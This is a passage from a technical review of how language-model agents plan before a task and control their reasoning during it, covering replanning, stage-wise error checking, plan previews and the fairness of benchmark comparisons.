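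In another test, the checker did not receive the current image. The robot replanned after every 13 movements on average, compared with every 37 when the checker had the image, but its success rate was only 63.7%, lower than with no checker at all. Frequent replanning therefore didn't help when the trigger was uninformative. Raising the replanning threshold from 0.2 to 0.4 lowered success to 77.4%, while lowering it to 0.1 led to more replanning with almost no benefit.

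Unlike the agent in Crafter, the robot did best when it planned most often. This may be because its model had learned from demonstrations and made consistent plans, so each new plan mostly corrected small errors. If so, Q would be high in the formula for instability.

### Finding which stage failed

A bad result can have causes other than a bad plan. *ReTAC* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) separates the possible causes in a system that answers questions about space and distance in videos. The model first tries to answer directly and lists what it needs to know, marking each item as supported or unresolved. If every item is supported, the system returns the answer. Otherwise the model plans how to get the missing information, uses tools such as an object detector, and reasons from the results.

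The checks then run in the order of the work:

1. Does the plan cover everything the question requires, and can the tools provide it?
2. Do the video frames and tool outputs support each observation?
3. Does the answer follow from the observations?

The system checks the plan, then the observations, then the reasoning, and stops at the first stage that fails. This order helps because a gap in the plan can cause missing observations, which can cause bad reasoning. The check on the plan doesn't use the video or the answer, so a plausible answer can't hide a gap in the plan. Depending on the fault, the system replans, repeats an observation or redoes the reasoning, and it keeps any earlier results that the fault doesn't affect.

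One question was about the order in which a table, a lamp and a stool appear in a video. The model correctly found them in frames 10, 4 and 16, but answered in the order the question listed them. The plan and observations passed their checks, so the system redid only the reasoning and put the lamp first. A full restart would have searched the video again for information the system already had.

The system raised the average score on one benchmark from 47.7% to 53.5% with Qwen3-VL-8B and from 61.0% to 62.4% with GPT-5.5. With all three models tested, correcting only the faulty part took fewer model calls than a full restart. It scored higher than a full restart with two of the models and 0.08 points lower with the third, Gemini 3.1 Pro.

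About 30% of the problems that went beyond a direct answer triggered a correction. Roughly two thirds of these corrections turned a wrong answer into a right one, and fewer than 3% did the reverse. This is much better than the early results on self-correction, even though the same model does most of the checking. The system gives the model specific questions and the original evidence, and ordinary programs check references and calculations. Allowing three corrections instead of two improved Qwen's score slightly and lowered the other two models' scores.

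### Showing the plan before the reasoning

Rejecting a plan wastes the least work when the model has not yet built on it. In *PLANTAIN*, Liang, Berant and colleagues (2025) trained reasoning models to think briefly, show the user a plan, and only then continue to the answer. If the user rejects the plan, a procedure called Rewind-and-Repeat adds it to a list of failures and prompts the model for a different one. If the user rejects every plan, the model continues with one of them at random.

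They fine-tuned Qwen3 models on 125 examples of this format, then used reinforcement learning to reward the format, correct code and helpful plans. A language model simulated the user and received the question and the plan, but not the hidden reasoning. The table shows averages for Qwen3-8B on mathematics, programming, database queries and reading comprehension.

| Method | Accuracy, 4,096-token limit | Thinking tokens before the first response | Accuracy, 8,192-token limit |
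|---|---|---|---|
| Think, then answer | 59.0% | 1,538 | 63.5% |
| Show a plan, then answer | 61.6% | 520 | 64.5% |
| Show a plan that the judge can reject | 64.8% | 571 | 65.4% |
| Judge can reject the finished answer | 63.6% | 3,348 | – |

Showing the plan first cut the wait for a response by about two thirds. When a judge could reject plans, accuracy was 5.8 points higher than with ordinary reasoning. The gain shrank to 1.9 points when the models had twice as many tokens, so much of it came from finishing within the token limit. Rejecting finished answers raised accuracy almost as much as rejecting plans, so the judge's feedback also mattered. Rejecting plans mainly saves the user from waiting for an answer that will turn out to be wrong.

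The measured waiting time ends at the first plan, even if the judge rejects it, and most people would find a plan less useful than an answer. The judge rejected 22% of first plans and accepted the next attempt in about 62% of those cases. Real users might reject different plans, especially when the model has misunderstood what they want. The judge saw only the question, so it couldn't detect such misunderstandings.

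### What to keep from the old plan

Replacing a whole plan often discards parts that still work. Yuan, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Replan, Repair, or Edit?*, tested this on travel itineraries after a flight, hotel or attraction became unavailable. In cases with a single disruption, the best system that replanned from scratch succeeded 97.0% of the time, and one that repaired the old itinerary succeeded 96.8% of the time. In the successful cases, replanning made an average of 6.6 changes and kept 65% of the original arrangements, while repair made one change and kept 93%. The replanning system was not told to preserve anything, so the result shows only what replanning does by default.

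Tewari (2026), in *When AI Agents Should Repair, Replan, or Abandon*, derives a rule for choosing between the two. The more of the plan a failure affects, the weaker the case for repair. If one randomly chosen action in a plan of n actions fails, the expected number of actions to recheck is

1 + R / n

where R is the number of pairs in which one action depends on the other, directly or through other actions. In a chain of ten actions, R is 45 and the agent has to recheck 5.5 actions on average. With two separate chains of five, R is 20 and the number falls to 3. If all ten actions are independent, only the failed one needs attention.

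The rule also penalizes each change to the plan. Suppose every change to an itinerary costs the traveler $10 in phone calls and lost deposits. Replanning makes 5.6 more changes than repair, so, ignoring computation, the repaired trip is preferable unless the new one is better by more than $56. If planning used no resources, Tewari argues, the only reason to keep an old plan would be that other people or agents rely on it. This follows from the basic model, which assumes that a new plan is always the best one available. Language models often write plans that fall short of the best, and the results from Crafter suggest that constant replanning can do harm even when nobody else depends on the plan. Tewari tested the theory with numerical simulations, not with working agents.

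An agent also has to keep track of what it has already done. In *SAGE* (2026), a program works out the current state from the completed actions, and the model then rewrites only the rest of the failed subgoal. This method recovered as often as replanning the whole task, with 2.4 to 3.3 times fewer model calls. Models don't reliably preserve completed steps on their own. In *Plan-and-Patch* (2026), only about 40% of repaired plans for household tasks were readable by the program and left every completed step unchanged. For a crafting game, the figures were 55% and 74% with two kinds of planner. Some of the altered steps may only have been reworded, but having a program lock completed steps is safer than asking the model to copy them.

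Deciding what to do with failed plans is harder. Rewind-and-Repeat keeps them so that the model can avoid them. But Gemini 3 Flash repeated failed searches even with the failures in its context, and models that reread their own mistakes tend to stick to them. Paglieri and colleagues' agent deletes the old plan whenever it writes a new one but keeps up to 16 recent observations as evidence. It could still write the same bad plan again later.

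## How the two kinds are evaluated and compared

Pre-task planning and control during reasoning need partly different measurements. A pre-task method makes one choice per question, so researchers can test it by running the same questions with and without the plan. A controller intervenes at different points in different reasoning traces, and its good and bad interventions can cancel out in an average score.

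### What a plan has to show

A plan has to outperform both the question alone and the best simple prompt. On GPT-4o mini, simply asking for step-by-step reasoning gave most of the gain that Khan's rules did.

The cost of a plan depends on how many problems share it. If preparing the plan uses C tokens, N problems share it and following it adds c tokens to each, the cost per problem is

C / N + c

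A search that tests 60 scaffolds on 100 problems each, at 10,000 tokens per attempt, uses 60 million tokens. If the best scaffold saves 2,000 tokens per problem, it takes 30,000 problems to save as many tokens as the search used.

The same calculation applies to a trained controller. One pass through MetaCtrl's 7,500 training problems, with eight attempts at each, produces 60,000 traces of about 1,300 tokens, or 78 million tokens in total. MetaCtrl saves about 1,200 tokens per problem on MATH-500, so it would take roughly 65,000 such problems to save as many tokens as that pass used. Wen and colleagues don't subtract these training tokens from the savings they report.

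A plan transfers if it also helps models that were not used to write or select it. Results for each model are more useful than an average here, because the same scaffold can help one model and harm another.

When a planned attempt fails, either the plan or its execution may be at fault. Researchers can separate the two by changing the plan while keeping the executor fixed. *A Think Block Is Conditioning, Not a Plan* (2026) did this for image generation, where a model writes reasoning and a generator then draws the picture. The pictures scored 1.27 on the WISE benchmark with the model's own 131-word reasoning, and 1.24 with one sentence from a small model that had never seen the generator. The benchmark's own description of the intended picture raised the score to 1.51, which suggests that the generator could have done better with a better plan. However, an automatic judge gave these scores.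 When two people compared 40 of the pictures, they put the advantage of the benchmark's description at 0.03 instead of 0.24.

### What a controller has to show

A controller that ends every trace early will save tokens, and one that lengthens every trace may gain accuracy, so a test has to report both token use and accuracy. The choice of problems also affects the result. *To Think or Not to Think* (2026) compared longer and shorter answers to the same questions. Length made little difference on easy questions or on questions the model almost never solved. On questions it solved some of the time, accuracy was highest when the answer was about as long as the model's average correct answer, or slightly shorter. A controller could therefore show no loss of accuracy on a benchmark of very easy and very hard problems, yet lose accuracy on problems in between.

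Final accuracy also doesn't measure how often a controller misses errors or raises false alarms. To count these, researchers can copy a trace at the moment of an intervention and let one copy continue without it. Suppose a controller stops 100 traces. With more reasoning, six would have gone from wrong to right and four from right to wrong. Stopping therefore changed the result in ten traces, although the number of correct answers fell by only two. Because sampling is random, researchers need to run several continuations of each copy.

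A controller's overhead includes the tokens it writes and reads, the memory it occupies and any delay while the reasoner waits.

### Recovery from planted errors

Planted errors are easier to study than natural ones, which researchers have to find first. In the game of 24 with 4, 7, 8 and 8, for example, researchers could give the model a trace that says 4 + 8 = 13, let it continue, and record whether it identifies the mistake, how many tokens that takes and whether it still reaches 24.

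A controller that repairs errors may also disturb correct work, so the test should also include traces without errors. The numbers in this example are invented.

| Accuracy | No controller | With controller |
|---|---|---|
| Trace with a harmless edit | 80% | 76% |
| Trace with a planted error | 50% | 65% |

The error lowers accuracy by 30 points, and the controller recovers half of that loss. But the controller lowers accuracy by 4 points on traces without the error, so it improves overall accuracy only if the error occurs in more than about 21% of traces.

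The harmless edit is there because changing a trace can do damage by itself. *Why Pay for Long Reasoning When Rewrite Do Trick?* (2026) tested whether giving an agent a shorter record of its past reasoning makes it reason less later. With compact records, later reasoning was typically 39.2% shorter. As a control, the researchers reworded the records but kept them about the same length. Later reasoning stayed the same length, but the success rate fell from 68 of 69 attempts to 59 of 69. The rewording had evidently damaged the records, so the control couldn't show that length alone caused the difference.

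Planted errors may also be easier to notice than natural ones. The text around a model's own mistake usually fits it, whereas an inserted error can look out of place.

A multiple-choice format can also help, because an answer that is not among the options must be wrong. Open questions lack this check. In one example from Jiang and colleagues, Chain of Mindset had to find an angle in a zigzag line and got 44 degrees. Because 44 was not among the five options, it looked for other approaches and found the correct answer, 11.

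### Ruling out extra computation

Both kinds of method usually change how much the model writes, which can itself affect accuracy. Evaluators can control for this by giving every method the same token limit, or by giving the baseline extra attempts until it uses as many total tokens as the other method, then taking a majority vote over its answers.

However, testing at only one token budget can be misleading. Zhang and colleagues tested AutoMR with Qwen3-8B on MATH-500 under four token limits. It raised accuracy from 77.4% to 81.8% with 2,000 tokens, but only from 91.0% to 92.2% with 128,000. A tight limit also favors any method that shortens reasoning traces, as it probably did with MERA and PLANTAIN.

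To test whether the timing of interventions matters, researchers can move them to random moments while keeping their number and type the same. If accuracy doesn't change, reading the trace didn't help. Shen and colleagues ran a test of this kind, in which random takeovers did worse than the disagreement gate.

The fixed schedules that Wen and colleagues tried for MetaCtrl test only the position of the pauses. On GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, pausing every 300 tokens made the traces almost three times as long as with no controller and lowered accuracy from 32.8% to 29.0%. Their ablations don't include a random control, which would keep the pauses at paragraph ends and shuffle the actions among them. Their tests of general-purpose models as controllers partly make up for this. Those models chose from the same actions at the same kind of pause and were less accurate,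 so the choice of action must matter.

The usual control for an added plan or sentence is neutral text of equal length. In the image-generation study, the researchers replaced the model's reasoning with plausible photographic language of the same length. The pictures scored 0.83 with this filler, 0.88 with no reasoning and 1.27 with the real reasoning, so length can't explain the benefit.

### One sentence in the thinking block

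Kou, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Entertain, then Cancel*, used length-matched controls to study a single sentence in the thinking block, where a model writes its trace. They examined how models interpret ordinary words such as "some". "Some boys play" usually means that not all of them do, but logically "some" is compatible with "all". Thinking pushes most of the models they tested towards this literal reading. In one test, Qwen3-8B gave the everyday reading in 29.5% of its answers without thinking and in none with thinking.

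The researchers wrote a sentence about what the speaker intends to convey, to insert either at the start of the thinking block or just before its end. Two control sentences had the same length, 26 tokens. The neutral control was an instruction to reason carefully step by step, and the logic control was an instruction to check what the words strictly entail. An earlier neutral sentence had only 16 tokens, so the researchers reported its results separately.

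The table shows the results of opening the thinking block with each sentence. "Indirect answers" is the model's accuracy at understanding replies such as "I wore gloves" to the question "Did you leave fingerprints?"

| Opening sentence | Qwen3-8B: everyday reading of "some" | Qwen3-8B: indirect answers | Qwen3-32B: everyday reading of "some" | Qwen3-32B: indirect answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.0% | 83.5% | 15.4% | 83.5% |
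| Neutral | 2.6% | 77.5% | 10.3% | 84.9% |
| Logic | 9.0% | 78.9% | 9.0% | 80.4% |
| Intent | 12.8% | 78.2% | 29.5% | 84.6% |

The intent sentence had the largest effect on both models. With Qwen3-32B, the two controls lowered the everyday reading, so the increase must come from the content of the intent sentence. The result for Qwen3-8B is much weaker. The logic sentence, which was nearly the opposite instruction, still raised the everyday reading to 9.0%. That is 7 of 78 answers, compared with 10 of 78 for the intent sentence, a difference that could easily be chance.

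Qwen3-8B's accuracy on indirect answers fell by 5.3 points with the intent sentence, 6.0 with the neutral sentence and 4.6 with the logic sentence. Adding any sentence seems to have lowered accuracy by about the same amount. Without the controls, the drop with the intent sentence could have been mistaken for a side effect of thinking about intentions.

These results are all for the start of the thinking block, so they can't show whether the start is better than the end. That would require a control at each position:

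placement effect = (intent − neutral, at the start) − (intent − neutral, at the end)

Kou and colleagues also planned four remedies in advance, including a sentence at the start of thinking and a check before thinking ends. None met the standards they had set for it.

Other evidence favors intervening at the start. When Kou and colleagues cut Qwen3-8B's traces short and asked for an answer, the share of answers using the everyday reading of "some" rose from 35.8% with an empty trace to 52.0% after 128 tokens, then fell to 1.1% by the end. A sentence added late in the trace would have to reverse a conclusion the model had already reached. *Beyond the Opening* (2026) found that replacing just the first token of a trace changed how long the model went on reasoning, even when the researchers kept the text that followed it the same. After this edit, the models could still answer questions well,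 so it had not simply broken the trace. An opening can therefore affect later reasoning directly, as well as through the text it leads to.

Kou and colleagues also compared a prompt with an early stop. For questions about "some" and "or", a program took the answer the model would give after 128 tokens of thinking. On one set of these questions, this raised Qwen3-8B's accuracy from 1.2% to 20.5%, while an instruction in the prompt raised it to only 3.5%. Across all the tests, though, the instruction raised the score by 2.3 points and the early stop by 1.4. Neither method is in-task control. The program interrupts the trace, but at an effort limit set before the task from the question alone.

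### MetaCtrl and its baselines

Wen and colleagues compared MetaCtrl with several methods that set effort in advance. D-Prompt reminds the model to judge the problem's difficulty and adjust the length of its response. TALE estimates a token budget for each question. The table also includes ASAG, a rule that uses the model's confidence and attention to control reasoning as it proceeds. All figures are averages over four benchmarks.

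| Method | 7B DeepSeek: accuracy | 7B DeepSeek: tokens saved | 32B DeepSeek: accuracy | 32B DeepSeek: tokens saved | Qwen3-8B: accuracy | Qwen3-8B: tokens saved |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unaided | 53.3% | – | 62.3% | – | 67.0% | – |
| Skip the reasoning | 47.2% | 65.3% | 57.3% | 65.7% | 52.0% | 56.9% |
| D-Prompt | 52.0% | 4.6% | 60.3% | 6.9% | – | – |
| TALE | – | – | – | – | 65.0% | 26.0% |
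| ASAG | – | – | – | – | 69.9% | 31.2% |
| MetaCtrl | 59.0% | 47.3% | 62.1% | 45.6% | 70.5% | 50.0% |

MetaCtrl did better than the pre-task methods on all three reasoners. On Qwen3-8B it was only 0.6 points more accurate than ASAG, so its main advantage over a good fixed rule is that it uses fewer tokens.

On the 32B model, MetaCtrl used 45.6% fewer tokens with no gain in accuracy. This is still useful, because saving as many tokens by skipping the reasoning on randomly chosen problems would lower accuracy. It would mean skipping the reasoning on about 69% of problems, and average accuracy would fall to about 58.8%, compared with 62.1% for MetaCtrl. On the 7B model, the same random method would score about 48.9%, ten points below MetaCtrl.

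The accuracy gain on the 7B model is less certain. It averages 5.7 points, and AIME 2024 and GPQA Diamond account for 4.1 of them. On AIME, the rise from 50.0% to 56.7% is only two more correct answers, 17 instead of 15. On the 32B model, MetaCtrl solved one fewer AIME question, which accounts for the whole drop in average accuracy.

The AIME scores also seem to come from different numbers of runs. A single run on 30 questions can only give a multiple of 3.33%. MetaCtrl's main results are all such multiples, but some scores for other reward settings, such as 40.7% and 44.0%, are not, so they must be averages over several runs. If the 56.7% comes from one run, luck probably affected it more than it affected the scores it beat.

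On GPQA Diamond, the unaided 7B model scored 32.8%, not far above the 25% expected from guessing among four options. A distilled Llama model scored 26.3% unaided and 37.4% with MetaCtrl. The low unaided scores may mean the models often failed to finish or to give a readable answer. If so, MetaCtrl could raise accuracy just by getting them to finish.

Wen and colleagues count the tokens that the controller writes, but apparently not those it reads. Multiplying the number of tokens by the size of the model that processes them gives a rough measure of computation. By this measure, if the 4B controller reads every token of the trace once, the saving on the 7B model falls from 47.3% to about 17%. On the 32B model, which is much larger than the controller, it falls only from 45.6% to about 39%.

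A model can process input much faster than it generates output because it handles many input tokens at once, so waiting time falls by more than computation. MetaCtrl reduced the average time per problem by 49.5% to 73.3% across two Qwen3 models and three benchmarks, with the controller and reasoner sharing one GPU. These times include everything the controller does, so they are better evidence of practical savings than the token counts.

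### Chain of Mindset and methods that choose once

Jiang and colleagues compared Chain of Mindset with MRP, which chooses a reasoning method only once. They tested both on six benchmarks covering mathematics, estimation, programming, science and two kinds of visual problem.

| Average accuracy | Qwen3-VL-32B | Gemini 2.0 Flash |
|---|---|---|
| Question alone | 56.46% | 47.29% |
| ReAct with the same tools as Chain of Mindset | 56.42% | 47.07% |
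| Meta-Reasoner | 37.25% | 30.67% |
| MRP | 58.32% | 47.69% |
| Chain of Mindset | 63.28% | 52.41% |

With Qwen3-VL-32B, part of Chain of Mindset's lead over MRP comes from AIME 2025, where Chain of Mindset solved 22 of 30 problems and MRP solved 18. On the other five benchmarks, its lead averages 3.3 points.

The systems also had different resources. Chain of Mindset could run code and call a separate image-generation model, Nano Banana Pro, whereas MRP could choose only among ways of prompting. With Qwen3-VL-32B, Chain of Mindset scored 58.25% without its image mode, slightly below MRP, and 60.76% without its code mode. Choosing at every step may therefore have given little advantage without the image model.

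ReAct had the same tools and did no better than prompting with the question alone, so access to tools wasn't enough to improve results. But this comparison is questionable because the paper gives ReAct exactly the same four programming scores with both models, which is probably a copying error.

Jiang and colleagues did not match the token budgets either. Chain of Mindset used an average of 28,400 tokens per problem with Qwen3-VL-32B. A fairer test would give MRP the same number of tokens for repeated attempts and a majority vote.

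### The same system with and without feedback

Two complete systems differ in many ways, but AutoMR allows a closer comparison because the same kind of network can choose the reasoning structure before the task or during it. Zhang and colleagues tested three versions with 3-billion-parameter Llama and Qwen models. "Science" refers to multiple-choice questions from the MMLU-Pro benchmark.

| When AutoMR chooses the structure | MATH-500, Llama | MATH-500, Qwen | Science, Llama | Science, Qwen |
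|---|---|---|---|---|
| Once for all questions | 37.2% | 60.2% | 37.3% | 43.9% |
| Before each question | 50.0% | 66.2% | 45.7% | 47.1% |
| During each question | 50.2% | 69.6% | 48.9% | 49.4% |

Choosing a structure for each question in advance raised accuracy by an average of 7.6 points over using one structure for every question. Choosing it during the reasoning added another 2.3 points. The first gain was larger in all four columns, so most of the benefit came from the choice made before the reasoning began.

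This is the most direct evidence of how much the trace adds, but the setting is narrow. The main tests limited every method to 1,024 tokens, which leaves little room for anything unexpected to appear in a trace. The models were also small and did not produce long reasoning traces of their own. On MATH-500, choosing during the reasoning let Qwen solve 17 more problems and Llama one more.

### How fair the comparisons are

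The researchers who developed the in-task systems ran all of these comparisons, and they had much more reason to tune their own systems carefully than the competing ones.

The MetaCtrl study also tested a limited range of pre-task methods, which set or suggested the amount of reasoning but did not plan the solution. Wen and colleagues cite ThinkSwitcher and DiffAdapt, which choose a mode of reasoning based on the question, but did not test them. The results support controlling length during reasoning over setting it in advance with the tested methods, but they don't show how MetaCtrl compares with a good plan.

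Jiang and colleagues and Zhang and colleagues each compared Meta-Reasoner, which controls reasoning during a task, with MRP, which plans before it. Neither group had developed either method, so their results are the closest thing here to an independent comparison of the two kinds. The groups' results favored different methods, which gives some idea of how much the outcome depends on who runs the test. In Jiang and colleagues' tests with Qwen3-VL-32B, MRP was better on all six benchmarks, by an average of 21 points. In Zhang and colleagues' tests, Meta-Reasoner was better in 15 of 16 combinations of model and dataset, by up to 7.9 points.

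The groups used different models, problems and token limits, which could explain some of the reversal. Implementation is another likely cause, because Jiang and colleagues had no public code for either method and rebuilt both from the papers. Their version of Meta-Reasoner may not have worked as intended. It scored 19 points lower than asking Qwen3-VL-32B the question directly, even though the Meta-Reasoner paper reports that the method beat earlier ones.

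Even the unaided scores differ between studies. Wen and colleagues took most of their baseline results from the papers on ASAG and another method, TH2T. In their table, Qwen3-8B scores 59.9% on OlympiadBench unaided and 61.7% with DEER. Xiang and colleagues report 66.4% and 63.4% for the same model. The unaided traces were almost the same length in both studies, so the 6.5-point difference between the unaided scores probably comes from the choice of problems, the sampling settings or the scoring. That difference is larger than most of the gains either study reports for controlling the reasoning.
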